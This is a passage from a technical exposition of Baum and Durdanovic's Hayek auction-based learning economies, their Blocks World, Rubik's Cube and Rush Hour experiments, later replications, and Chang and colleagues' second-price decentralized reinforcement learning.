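In the two-route example, the useless rule P took half the reward in the better room, so the robot went to the worse one. In an auction, P can't be active alongside C, the agent that makes the winning move, because P has to buy the world before it can act.

Suppose C bids 98 for the right to earn the 100, and B1, which leads the robot to C's room, bids 96. B2, which leads to the room worth 60, bids 58. P must bid more than 98 to get a turn, so it bids 99, does nothing, and sells the world to C.

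| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 96 to the world | 99 from P | 3 |
| P | 99 to B1 | 98 from C | −1 |
| C | 98 to P | 100 from the world | 2 |

P loses a point, and if it is new, the program removes it after this run. B1 still outbids B2 at the junction, so the robot goes to the right room even while P is there. Whatever the exact numbers, an agent that leaves the world unchanged has to buy it for more than C's bid and sell it for C's bid, so it loses money every time. If P's action also cut the reward to 80, C would bid about 78 and P would lose 21.

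The auction also removes Lane's less obvious free rider, the version of C that made the right move without paying the rule before it. The agent that makes the last move must first buy the world from its previous owner, so the agent before it always gets paid. Extra copies of a good agent do no harm either. Two copies of B1 would each have bid 50 when they shared the income, but here only one wins the auction and keeps the whole payment.

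### Why a newcomer should have to raise the reward

Baum and Durdanovic generalise from cases like this one. Their argument has four premises:

1. Everything of value has an owner.
2. Owners give things up only in trades they accept.
3. Payments between agents conserve money.
4. Agents are rational, in the sense that they accept only trades on which they profit.

Suppose a newcomer makes a profit of 10. Conservation means that this money came either from other agents or from the world. Under the first two premises, the newcomer couldn't take money from other agents without trading. But rational agents don't accept trades that lose them money, so the newcomer's partners didn't pay for its profit. The money must have come from the world, so the newcomer raised the system's total reward.

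If this is right, the problem of building a good system divides into many smaller ones. The program can test new agents one at a time and keep those that make money, without evaluating the system as a whole.

#### Ownership

Selling the whole world to one agent settles who owns the reward, but it means that only one agent can act at a time, so the system gives up the parallel activity that Holland wanted. Agents also can't sell information to each other, so an agent that notices something useful can profit from it only by buying the world and acting. Baum and Durdanovic thought that very hard problems might need agents that trade information, but they had not found a way to make this work.

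#### Voluntary trade

An owner refuses to sell by outbidding everyone else in the next auction. It pays the bid to itself, so its only cost is tax.

The right to refuse depends on the rule that the highest bid wins. Suppose the program instead drew the winner by lot, with odds in proportion to the bids, as ZCS does. P could then bid 10 against C's 98 and win about one draw in eleven. When it won, it would pay B1 only 10 and later sell the world to C for 98, making a profit of 88 for doing nothing. B1 would have to sell for 10 even though C had offered 98.

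Other transactions in Hayek3 are not voluntary. Rich agents must create children, and children must hand over a tenth of their profits. In an earlier version, the agents' own code set this share. Baum and Durdanovic chose such figures by asking what an owner might reasonably have agreed to, and they admit that imposing them resembles fixing prices. This probably matters little for the profit share, since they report that varying it from zero to a quarter made hardly any difference to performance.

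#### Conservation

Starting capital comes out of the creator's account, so replacing failed agents doesn't create money, though it could in some of Holland's systems. Money enters only as reward and leaves through the tax and the first bid of each run. These losses don't weaken the argument, because no agent can profit from them.

#### Rationality

Accepting only profitable trades is too weak a requirement. Suppose an established agent E leads to a state worth 100 but bids only 60 because it has had no serious rival. A newcomer N leads to a state worth 80 and bids 70. N wins and makes 10, and the seller gets 10 more than before. Everyone who trades makes a profit and the payments balance, but E loses its profit of 40 without taking part in the trade, and the system earns 80 instead of 100.

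The argument also needs agents to bid close to what their moves are worth. If E had bid 95, N could not have outbid it without making a loss. Baum's claim that new agents can enter only if they are worth more than their direct competitors holds only once competition has pushed up the competitors' bids. Hayek3 does put upward pressure on bids. A mutated copy of E that bids 75 would beat N and make 25 points, and another that bids 90 would beat the first copy. The argument describes the eventual result of this competition better than it describes each step.

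Economists make a similar assumption in the First Theorem of Welfare Economics, which holds that when a market is fully competitive and everything that matters has a price, its equilibrium can't be changed to benefit one person without harming another. Baum presented his result as an analogue of this theorem in a 1998 manifesto. According to the abstract, reprinted in a reading group's notes (Emergent Epistemology Salon, *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, 2007), he proved the result for rational agents, whose computing power may be limited. He conjectured that an economy could start with agents that are not rational and still learn in a feasible time, and he supported this conjecture with two working systems.

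### Leaving rationality to evolution

The agents in Hayek3 start as random code, so they are far from rational. Baum and Durdanovic expected agents that make bad trades to lose their money to the others and disappear, eventually leaving only agents that trade sensibly.

Miller and Drexler had given a reason to think simple programs could manage this. In laboratory auctions, people who could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens quickly arrived at the prices that economic theory predicts. Spencer Star got comparable efficiency from software traders with simple decision procedures. But a trader in such a market has usually been told what a token is worth to it. Most of the problem for a Hayek agent is working out the value of a state that may be hundreds of moves from any reward.

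Bankruptcy is also an imprecise test, because it depends on an agent's total earnings and not on each trade. Suppose agent Y makes 20 points in each of nine kinds of problem. In a tenth kind, where the reward is 100, it pays 120 for a position that is a dead end. Over ten problems, one of each kind, Y makes 180 points and loses 120, so it stays in business. Agent X can then profit from Y's mistake. In the tenth kind of problem, X pays 99 to outbid the agents that would have solved it, moves to the dead end and sells that position to Y for 120. X makes 21 points each time, and the system misses a reward of 100.

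X is a parasite, although every payment balances and no agent has stolen anything. It lasts until evolution finds a version of Y without the mistake. That version would earn 120 points more than Y for every ten problems if it could take over Y's other work, but the right mutation may take a long time to appear.

The reading group raised the same concern, which they called "market charlatanism", in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence (Take Two)* (2008). They asked whether it is easier to invent a working fusion reactor or to defraud investors with a false claim to one. They also described the opposite error, in which an agent has a good idea but no "business sense". An agent whose actions lead to a state worth 100 will never get a turn if it estimates that state's value at 30 and a mediocre rival bids 40. A Hayek3 agent needs both good actions and a good estimate,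 and a random mutation that improves one doesn't improve the other.

The group also doubted the analogy with real economies because prices help people use knowledge that is scattered among them, whereas a program can read anything in the computer's memory. A cleaner mathematical method might therefore work better in a program. This is a fair objection to using Hayek's economics as a model, but it applies less to Baum's Hayek machine. Baum wanted prices mainly to divide credit among agents, which is still a problem when all the data are in one place.

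The argument has a further limit, even if every agent is perfectly rational, because it considers only one newcomer at a time. Suppose a problem needs two new moves, and the first is worthless until another agent can make the second. The agent that makes the first move pays for the world, finds no buyer at a good price and goes broke before an agent that can make the second appears. Hayek3 partly avoids this by letting an agent take many actions in one turn, so a single agent can make both moves. Evolution then has to find the longer program all at once.

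### Owners that refuse to sell

The right to refuse is useful when the owner can earn more than the bidders offer. If its next move can earn 100 and the highest offer is 60, it should keep the world. But an owner can also refuse to sell because it has set its price too high.

In human economies, holdouts cause the most trouble when a buyer needs many pieces of property at once. A railway company may need fifty plots of land, and the owner of any one plot can demand most of the railway's profit. Baum's design avoids this problem because it has only one piece of property to buy.

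A simpler kind of holdout is still possible. Suppose agent O has bought the world for 55 and could earn 60 by itself. Another agent could earn 100 from the same position and bids 80. O overestimates its own next move and bids 90, so it keeps the world and earns 60. The system has lost 40 points, and O has made 5 when it could have made 25 by selling. The mistake doesn't bankrupt O, so it survives until a competitor with better judgment appears, perhaps a copy of O that bids 60 in that position. The copy would sell the world for 80, so it could pay up to 80 for it and would outbid O.

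An owner that does nothing does not survive as long, at least in the puzzles that Baum and Durdanovic used. Each run ends after a limited number of actions, and an owner that has blocked the others until then gets no reward and loses the price it paid. In a task that never ended, it would pay that price once and could then keep the world for only a small tax. With a program of 1,000 instructions, the tax would be a thousandth of a point per auction, so 500 spare points would let it hold the world for 500,000 auctions.

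Rent is a remedy for this. In Miller and Drexler's design, programs pay rent for the memory they occupy, and the system evicts any that can't pay. A bibliography entry for Baum and Durdanovic's *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies* (1998) lists rent, inherited wealth and intellectual property among the features of Hayek2.

An owner could be charged rent on the whole world each time it keeps the world by outbidding the others. If the rent were a tenth of the owner's bid, O would pay 9 points to keep the world with a bid of 90. Its profit of 5 would become a loss of 4, and it would eventually go broke. The copy that sells the world for 80 would pay no rent. Because the rent rises with the bid, an owner also has a reason not to exaggerate what the world is worth to it.

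Rent penalises an agent even when it has good reason to keep the world through several auctions. If the rent leaves the economy, it acts as another tax on agents that may be doing useful work. If the program distributes it among the other agents, they receive an income for doing nothing.

### Why bids have to rise along a chain

The auction rules also restrict which sequences of agents can last. An agent that receives no reward earns only the next agent's bid. If it pays 90 for the world and sells it for 50, it loses 40 each time. Baum and Durdanovic therefore observe that an arrangement is stable only if, on average, each agent's successors bid more than it does. If they bid less, a reward to the agent can make up the difference.

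This matters most when each agent has a single fixed bid, because that bid both determines which agent acts first and has to match what the agent will earn. A human programmer would naturally give the highest bids to the most urgent actions, which often come early.

A robot fetches parcels and sometimes has to recharge first. A delivery earns 60 points, and the fetching agent bids 50 whatever the state of the battery. The recharging agent applies only when the battery is low, and it has to bid more than 50 to act first. If it bids 55, it pays that amount, recharges the battery and sells the world to the fetching agent for 50, so it loses 5 points each time and goes broke. If it bids 45, it would make a profit by winning, but the fetching agent outbids it and the robot sets out with a low battery.

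The programmer can solve this by restricting the fetching agent to times when the battery is charged, but then the general rule's condition has to include its exceptions. Holland's default hierarchies were meant to avoid this by letting a narrow rule outbid a broad one. An exception can still survive if it earns a reward directly or leads to a more valuable position, but not if it only creates the conditions for a lower-bidding default to act.

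Stephanie Forrest proved in 1985 that the classifier language is universal, meaning it can express any computation. Baum and Durdanovic point out that this may no longer be true if the rules also have to be financially stable. Many programs a person could write in such a language would go broke when run. They say this is why Hayek1, whose rules resembled Holland's, could solve large problems only with rewards for partial progress.

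They credit the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig with finding the problem independently. *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (Lettau and Uhlig, 1995) used classifier systems to model people who follow rules of thumb. It compared the rules such a system learns with the best possible policy, which dynamic programming calculates by working backwards from future rewards. The system could settle on a worse policy even when the best one was among its rules, because bad decisions in good times can "feel better" than good decisions in bad times.

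Suppose a household has good and bad years equally often. A prudent saving rule applies every year and is worth 80 in good years and 40 in bad ones, an average of 60. A rule for spending everything applies only in good years and is worth 70. The household spends everything in good years because that rule has the higher average, although saving would have been worth 10 more. The saving rule's average is lower because it includes the bad years. Lettau and Uhlig suggested that this might explain why people's spending responds so strongly to temporary changes in income.

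The restriction still applies to any auction system with fixed bids, including the language-model economy of Qi and colleagues. Hayek3 loosens it by calculating each bid from the state of the world. The fetching agent can bid 50 when the battery is charged and nothing when it is low, so the recharging agent can buy the world for 45 and sell it for 50. A single agent can also act several times in one run, bidding 20 near the start and 80 near the end. Bids that depend on the state make agents harder to evolve, because each agent needs a formula that gives sensible bids in every state where it might win.

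## Hayek's experiments, with its rules kept and broken

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek3 mainly on Blocks World, a family of stacking puzzles that AI researchers had long used as a benchmark. Their version takes long sequences of moves to solve and gives no reward until the end.

### Copying a stack of blocks

The puzzle has four stacks of coloured blocks. Stack 0 is a template of n blocks, which the system can't touch. The other three stacks hold n blocks of the same colours in random order. The system has to copy the template onto stack 1, moving one block at a time from the top of one stack to another, and then declare that it is done. A correct copy earns n points. A wrong declaration or running out of moves earns nothing.

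For 200 blocks in three colours, the limit is about 3,170 actions, counting each grab and each drop. The best method that Baum and Durdanovic knew of needs about 1,270. There are roughly 10^95 possible templates of this size, so the system has to learn a method rather than memorise answers. Training began with one-block problems and moved on to larger ones as the success rate rose.

In the most successful runs, the agents could use NumCorrect, a hand-written function that counts how many blocks on stack 1 match the template, starting from the bottom. With it, Hayek3 learned within a few hundred thousand problems to copy 100-block templates almost every time. The best run solved nearly 90 per cent of 200-block problems. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, each making tens of moves, and only the last one collected a reward from the world. Classifier systems had rarely maintained chains of more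 than a few rules. After about a week of training on a 450 MHz Pentium II, the system solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

The population held 1,000 agents or more, and almost all of them bid according to the same simple formula, A × NumCorrect + B. The program applies the formula to the state that the agent's moves would lead to. A and B varied between agents, which fell into three groups:

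- Cleaners, of which there were only a few, take blocks off stack 1. Their B is positive.
- Stackers, about 1,000 of them, shuffle blocks between stacks 2 and 3 and put several on stack 1. Their B is small or negative.
- Closers declare that the copy is finished. Their B is slightly higher than the stackers'.

Small differences in B are enough to put the groups in the right order. Suppose A is 0.9 for every agent, and B is 0.5 for cleaners, 0 for stackers and 0.2 for closers. With a template of ten blocks, the highest bids from each group would be:

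| State of stack 1 | Cleaner | Stacker | Closer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom block is wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Cleaner |
| Four correct blocks, and a stacker can add two | 2.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 | Stacker |
| All ten blocks correct | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.2 | Closer |

While a wrong block is at the bottom, no stacker can raise NumCorrect, so the cleaner wins with its small constant bid. Once the stack is clean, the stacker that adds the most correct blocks outbids the rest. When the copy is complete, the cleaners and stackers can only spoil it, so a closer wins. Baum and Durdanovic programmed none of these roles. The bids also rise from one stage to the next, which they must do for the agents in a chain to stay solvent.

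The method fails when the next block needed is under five or ten others and no agent has a sequence of moves that uncovers it. This happens more often with more colours. In runs with ten or twenty colours, up to 3,000 agents evolved, and they consistently solved problems of up to 50 blocks.

Without NumCorrect, the agents had to build a count from an instruction that reads the colour at a given position. Hayek3 found an approximation that left out a check for empty positions, and with it solved problems of about 50 blocks. Reaching the exact count required several simultaneous changes to the code. Baum and Durdanovic then added an instruction that runs one of two pieces of code at random. This let an agent carry both the old and the new version, and earn an amount between what each would earn alone, until later mutations settled on one. With this instruction, Hayek3 consistently found the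 exact count, but the evolved version ran perhaps 100 times slower than NumCorrect. After a week, the system reliably solved only 20-block problems.

### Comparing Hayek3 with other learning methods

Baum and Durdanovic also tried other learning methods on Blocks World:

| Method | NumCorrect supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek3, best run | Yes | Nearly 90% of 200-block problems |
| Hayek3 | No | About 50 blocks |
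| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | Yes | 8 blocks |
| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | No | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming, best run | Tried both ways | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block problems |
| Hill climbing on programs | Not stated | About 4 blocks |

The neural network had an easier task, because the experimenters told it when the copy was complete. Programs that plan by searching had solved 100-block stacking problems by 1998, but they knew the goal in advance and started with every block separate on the table.

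The gap is too large to be explained by careless tuning of the rivals, but that doesn't show that the payments caused it. The neural network saw only the top five blocks of each stack and chose among at most six single moves. Before each decision, Hayek3 tried out about 1,000 sequences of moves on a copy of the world and took the one with the highest bid. Any method that compared so many useful sequences would have had an advantage. Baum and Durdanovic thought these longer sequences were essential because each one makes enough progress to show up in a simple count.

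Genetic programming is a closer comparison, since it evolved programs in the same language as Hayek3, but each program had to contain a whole solution. The comparisons don't include a system that kept Hayek3's agents and auction but graded the agents in some other way, such as by sharing the final reward equally among all that had acted.

### Rubik's Cube and Rush Hour

On Rubik's Cube, Hayek3 made progress for a few days and then stopped improving, whatever instructions and rewards Baum and Durdanovic gave it. In one run it solved 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. In another it started from thoroughly scrambled cubes and learned to put about ten of the small cubes in place, which is slightly more than one layer. As more of the cube is solved, the next step needs a longer sequence of moves to avoid undoing earlier work. Evolution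 can't build a long sequence piece by piece, because half of one is useless.

Rush Hour is a sliding puzzle in which the player moves cars back and forth on a six-by-six grid to let one of them out. Across all its runs, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the commercial set. The best run could solve nine at once, and a typical run about five. Genetic programming solved none of them, only simplified versions with some of the cars removed. Baum and Durdanovic published the bids from one solution, for a puzzle with a reward of 13:

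| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 | −0.85 |

The profits add up to 6.25, the reward minus the first bid. A1198 bid too much and lost 0.74 overall on this puzzle. It stayed in the population because it made money on other puzzles.

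Baum and Durdanovic hoped to get past such plateaus by evolving agents whose only job was to create other agents and live on a share of their profits. In Blocks World they compared this with a control in which the program threw away each new agent and used a random mutation instead. After a week the version with creator agents was doing 30 to 50 per cent better than the control. But matching patterns in other agents' code took so much computing time that this version did no better than the simpler Hayek3.

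### Breaking the rules

The most direct evidence for Baum's two principles comes from runs that broke them:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New agents receive money from outside the economy | Agents exploit the supply and stop cooperating on problems |
| A bug in the program creates money | The same, on more than one occasion |
| Tax above 0.00001 points per instruction | The economy can't get started, or only random agents remain |
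| A lottery picks each winner, with odds proportional to the bids | No run solves more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, or makes any progress on Rubik's Cube |

Baum and Durdanovic don't say how many runs of each kind they made. Ordinary runs took a day or more and varied considerably, so a handful of runs with a rule broken could be misleading. The lottery result is unlikely to be luck, because six blocks is so far below 100. They describe the other changes without giving scores.

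#### Outside money

These runs test the conservation of money directly, and the results were as expected from the argument. In an economy that trains on problems of up to 200 blocks, each new agent starts with 200 points. If those points came from outside the economy and the newcomer could spend them all, one failed newcomer would bring in as much money as 20 solved ten-block problems. An agent could then earn more by selling worthless positions to newcomers than by stacking blocks.

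The bugs are informative because nobody planned them. Someone trying to break a system may choose a change that is sure to break it, but these programmers were trying to build a working economy, and selection favored agents that exploited the leak before the programmers noticed it.

#### High taxes

The collapse under high taxes is weaker evidence. A tax leaves the payments between agents balanced and only makes acting and bidding more expensive.

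Suppose 1,000 agents each execute 50 instructions per auction, and a ten-block problem takes ten auctions. The agents then execute 500,000 instructions for a reward of 10 points. At Hayek3's usual rate, the tax on those instructions is half a point. At ten times that rate it is 5 points, which the economy can still afford. At a hundred times it is 50 points, and even a perfect set of agents would go broke. The same would happen in any system that charges its agents more than they can earn, regardless of its property rules.

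#### The lottery

Baum and Durdanovic used the lottery run to test property rights, since an owner can't refuse to sell if a low bid sometimes wins. But the lottery also harms the system in a way unrelated to property rights, because it often puts the wrong agent in control.

In the earlier state with four correct blocks, one stacker can add two more and bids 5.4. If the other 999 agents can't make progress and bid about 3.6 each, the useful stacker always wins an ordinary auction but has only about a 1 in 670 chance of winning the lottery. Closers are a worse problem, because one that wins too early ends the attempt. If ten of the 1,000 agents are closers, each draw has about a 1 per cent chance of ending the attempt, and only 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 draws. A population that evolved under a lottery would look different, but random choice would still add errors at every step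 of a long chain.

The lottery run shows that Hayek3 needs its highest bidder to win, but not why. Two other experiments, which Baum and Durdanovic do not report, could separate the explanations. One would keep the ordinary auction and add random moves to the world, introducing the errors without violating property rights. The other would let the highest bidder act but make it pay the seller only a randomly chosen losing bid, which would violate property rights without changing which agent acts.

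### Rebuilding Hayek4

Baum and Durdanovic's next system, Hayek4, used a more powerful language, and they reported that it evolved a set of rules that could solve Blocks World problems of any size. Kwee and colleagues tried to reproduce Hayek4 in 2001 at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. Their version found reliable solutions to small problems, but it typically stopped improving once it reached stacks of five blocks, and it never found the general solution.

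Kwee and colleagues first tested the solution that Baum and Durdanovic had reported. With only its five rules and no new agents, the economy reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When they allowed new agents, with mutation still switched off, progress became much slower. Each new agent in their system bids slightly more than its rivals, so it wins as soon as its rule applies. Kwee and colleagues thought that new agents were probably interrupting the five good rules. A larger problem takes more auctions, which gives new agents more chances to interrupt.

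Hayek3 had a similar problem, though its published scores don't reflect it. Baum and Durdanovic calculated those scores only from problems in which no new agent appeared, because newcomers often caused failures. This fairly measures what the established agents can do, since a user can stop creating new ones at any time. But the system's performance during training was worse than these scores.

Kwee and colleagues changed three things, either to improve performance or to make the program easier to write:

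- Each agent had a single rule, where the original allowed several.
- Every solved problem paid 100 points, where the original paid more for larger problems.
- Temporal-difference learning adjusted each agent's bid towards its income. In the original, bids changed only through selection.

The single rule can't have made the task impossible, since the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported still solved it. It may have made the solution harder to find, because each agent could do less alone and needed more partners. The adjusted bids may also have caused problems. If a newcomer pays 101 for a position worth 100, the seller's own bid moves up towards 101, and the next newcomer has to offer still more. Prices could then climb for a while with no increase in reward. Qi and colleagues mention that Baum had seen speculative bubbles of this kind with adaptive bids, and their own economy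 worked best with fixed ones. Kwee and colleagues didn't test which change mattered, if any did.

They wrote that keeping Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art", whereas Baum and Durdanovic had described their results as largely robust to changes in the settings. The rebuilt system kept both property rights and conservation and still stalled, which counts against the idea that these are enough to make an economy of this kind work. The failure doesn't refute the original result, because the rebuilt system differed from the original in three known ways.

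### One bit of memory

Kwee and colleagues had more success with a small maze, in which a robot starts at the left or right end and has to reach food in the middle. On the way it passes one of two places that look identical to it, but it must go east in one and west in the other. They gave the system a one-bit register that agents can read and change.

After about 1,000 attempts, the economy had learned to solve the maze from both ends. Its agents ensured the register held 0 before the robot reached the left-hand place and 1 before it reached the right-hand one. One agent then moved east if the register held 0, and another moved west if it held 1. The population of agents had grown to 1,000 or more during these attempts and ended at eight.

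The agents that write to the register don't move the robot, but they survive. Each one buys the world, changes the register and sells the world to an agent that could not have acted without that change. In Holland's systems, it was hard to distinguish a rule that posted a useful message from a free rider. Hayek distinguishes them by price, because a useless write would leave the world worth no more than before.

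The solution wasn't quite optimal. When the robot started on the left with the register at 0, one agent changed the register to 1 so that the agent for going north could act, and another then changed it back. The run took six auctions when four would have been enough. There was almost no incentive to remove the detour, because every agent bid 100 for a reward of 100, with no discount for delay. The unnecessary agent therefore paid 100 and got 100 back.

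Equal bids also left no profit for the agents to share, since the first bid used up the whole reward. An agent needed more than 1,000 points to have offspring, and the richest one in the published solutions had 951. The economy had therefore probably stopped producing new agents, which would explain why it kept this detour in its solution. The failure on Blocks World had the opposite cause, since new agents came often enough there to disrupt a solution.

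### Later economies with outside money

No independent group seems to have repeated the 200-block result. Later systems borrowed the design, but two of them fund new agents from outside, which had ruined cooperation in Baum's experience.

*Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver* (Schaul, 2005), a master's thesis that Baum helped to supervise, applies a Hayek-style economy to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing barrels into storage places. A bank gives each new agent its starting money, collects taxes and pays the reward for a solved level. Schaul added a special tax on agents that win an auction and then do nothing, so that they could not hold the world for long.

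The economy reliably solved levels with one barrel. With its full set of instructions, it also solved the first traditional level but never learned to do so efficiently, and it failed on the next four. Schaul averaged most results over 10 to 15 runs, more than Baum and Durdanovic report for any experiment, but he excluded the unsuccessful runs.

Schaul's agents hardly cooperated. On the one-barrel levels, a single agent nearly always did all the work, and its bid only had to be high enough to keep the others out. Schaul blamed the lack of any reward before the end, which makes cooperation slow to evolve. This can't be the whole explanation, since chains of hundreds of agents formed in Hayek3 under the same condition. Schaul's agents had powerful hand-written instructions, such as one that takes a barrel to a chosen place, so they had little need for partners on easy levels. The bank's money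 may have contributed too, but he didn't compare runs with and without it.

Qi and colleagues also give each new agent a starting sum without deducting it from the parent. Their economy of language-model agents still improved with training, and one safeguard may have helped. When an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the program removes it, resets the other agents' wealth to what it was before the task, and runs the task again. The survivors can't keep what the bankrupt agent paid them in that last attempt, so they earn much less from selling bad positions to newcomers that then go bankrupt.

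This economy also withstood changes resembling those that ruined Hayek3. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the rent tenfold lowered average accuracy from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent. On a test of financial research, removing the auction lowered it from 52.5 to 48 per cent, still above the 45 per cent of a single agent with all the tools. When Qi and colleagues stopped replacing bankrupt agents with corrected versions, accuracy fell to 26 per cent. A new agent in Hayek3 was a random program or a blind mutation, so an economy that lost its good agents could not easily replace them. In this economy, a language model writes each new agent's instructions and carries them out, so even a badly run market contains agents that can do part of the task.

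## Later auction systems and what has been proved about them

Baum wanted each agent's bid to match the future reward from using that agent, but winners in his auctions pay what they bid, so they profit only by bidding less than that reward. In 2020 Michael Chang and four colleagues changed the price the winner pays and proved in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for the whole system is then an equilibrium among agents that each pursue their own profit.

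### Paying the second-highest bid

Suppose agent A's move takes a robot to a position worth 100 and agent B's move takes it to one worth 80. B bids 80. When the winner pays its own bid, A earns nothing if it bids 100 but earns 19 if it bids 81. A does best by bidding just above B, so it has to guess B's bid. If it guesses 60 and bids 61, B wins and the system gets 80 instead of 100.

In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

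| A's bid | A's profit, first-price | A's profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0 (B wins) | 0 (B wins) |
| 81 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 120 | −20 | 20 |

A's bid now determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If A bids 100, it wins whenever winning is profitable, so no other bid can do better, whatever B does. B has no reason to exaggerate either, because to win it would have to pay 100 for a position worth 80 to it.

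Bidding below the true value is called shading. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the standard formula for first-price auctions among n similar bidders who don't know one another's values. Each bids (n − 1)/n of its own value, which is half with two bidders and 90 per cent with ten. Shading compounds in a chain because each bid is the previous agent's income. If every agent bids half of what it expects to receive, a reward of 100 leads to bids of 50 for the last move, 25 for the move before it and 12.5 for the move before that.

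### From truthful bids to the best policy

The quantity Baum had in mind is known in reinforcement learning as the optimal Q-value. It is the reward for taking an action now plus the discounted reward from acting as well as possible afterwards. In Chang's system, each agent has one fixed action and a learned formula for its bids. As in Hayek, the winner collects any reward and sells the resulting state, so

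value of winning = reward + γ × highest bid in the next auction

If the later agents bid their Q-values, this sum equals the agent's own Q-value, which is also its best bid under the second-price rule. The highest bid wins, so the system always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is the best policy by definition.

For tasks with a limited number of steps, the proof works backwards from the last step. No auction follows that step, so each action there is worth only its reward, and agents do best to bid that reward. This determines what agents one step earlier can expect to receive, so they also do best to bid truthfully, and so on back to the start.

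By the theorem, the agents are in a Nash equilibrium when each bids its optimal Q-value, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. In tasks of limited length, this is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

The theorem assumes that bids can depend on the full state of the world, that each agent maximises its profit from the current sale alone, and that no budget limits its bids. The set of agents is also fixed, so "best" means the best these agents' actions allow. The theorem doesn't cover finding good agents, which took most of the effort in Hayek3. It also doesn't cover hoarding, because the agents have no savings and can't go bankrupt.

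Other equilibria can be bad. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and earns 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the system keeps taking the worse action. Excluding inferior strategies rules out this case in theory, but a learning agent gets no signal to lower a bid that never costs it anything.

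### Truthful bids or balanced payments

The second-price rule conflicts with conservation of credit. Suppose the top two bids in the next auction are 100 and 80. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of settling the sale:

| Rule | Winner pays | Previous agent receives | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | 100 | 100 | Bidders profit by shading |
| Vickrey | 80 | 100 | 20 points come from nowhere |
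| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 80 | 80 | The previous agent gets 20 too little |

The plain Vickrey rule also allows what Chang's group calls a market bubble. If the winner bids 1,000 instead of 100, it still pays 80 but the previous agent receives 1,000. Any agent that leads to this state then looks ten times as valuable as it is.

Their remedy was to give every action two agents. Both copies have the same Q-value, so the top two bids are equal when they bid truthfully. If both bid 100, all three rules make the winner pay 100 and the previous agent receive 100.

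Copies discourage overbidding only if they bid alike. If one agent bids 100 while its copy and all the others bid 0, the bad equilibrium remains. In the main experiments, the two copies used the same neural network to calculate their bids, so a network that bid too much usually had to pay too much.

### Tests on small tasks

The experiments restricted bids to between 0 and 1, which limited the size of any bubble. In the simplest test, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Second-price auctions in which bidders had copies produced bids closest to these rewards and selected the best action most reliably.

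The next test was a corridor of six squares with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without copies, none of the three payment rules led to the best route. Bids fell almost to zero under the two rules that conserve credit. Bids stayed high under the plain Vickrey rule, but the agent for moving away from the goal outbid the agent for moving towards it, even with copies. With copies, the credit-conserving Vickrey rule produced the most accurate bids and learned fastest.

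A third test showed how underpaying an agent can leave the system stuck. In one room, a robot can earn 0.3 by staying or 0.5 by going next door, where another agent earns 0.5 by bringing it back. Going back and forth is best. The only other move next door leads to endless losses, so the agent for that losing move bids 0. Under the credit-conserving rule, the price of a position is the second-highest bid, here 0, so the agent that takes the robot next door is paid nothing for getting it there. The agent that keeps the robot in the first room can sell that room again at a better price, so the robot never leaves. Adding a copy of the agent that brings the robot back raises the second-highest bid, and the robot is no longer stuck.

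The same system learned to straighten images of handwritten digits by choosing two of six rotations and shifts, so that a ready-made classifier could read them. It succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time. These chains are short compared with the hundreds of agents that Hayek3 used to copy a stack of blocks, and each result averages only three to five runs.

### Keeping credit for separate decisions apart

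In a further test, the auction system adapted faster than a single central learner when a robot that had learned to reach a green square had to reach a blue one instead. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*. They imagined a burrito kitchen where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change the choice of meat but not the other two cooks' work.

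Their criterion concerns the corrections a learner makes after an attempt. Given what happened and what the learner was like beforehand, the correction to one decision must carry no information about the correction to another. A programmer can check this without any training, by looking for a hidden quantity in the algorithm that feeds into several corrections:

- Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, all fail. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the same total enters every correction.
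- Temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead fail because one sum of rewards enters the corrections for several steps.
- One-step temporal-difference methods pass if no two states in the sequence lead to the same next state. The decisions must also have separate adjustable parameters, which rules out the usual design with one neural network for all actions.

The auction system with copies passes, as does Q-learning with a table. Chang and colleagues tested the auction system on tasks of two or three decisions, then changed each task so that one decision had to be different. The auction system relearned faster than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, after each of the nine changes. When only the last of three decisions had to change, it was 13.9 times as fast. PPO had partly unlearned the first two decisions, which were still correct, and had to learn them again.

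Giving PPO a separate network for each action narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a test of forgetting, however, that version returned to an earlier task as quickly as the auction system did, so separate networks were enough for that result.

Independent credit limits how far a wrong payment spreads through the system but doesn't correct it. In the discussion of Hayek, agent X sold a dead end to the mistaken agent Y. X could have perfectly independent credit and still be a parasite.

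### Competition without exact copies

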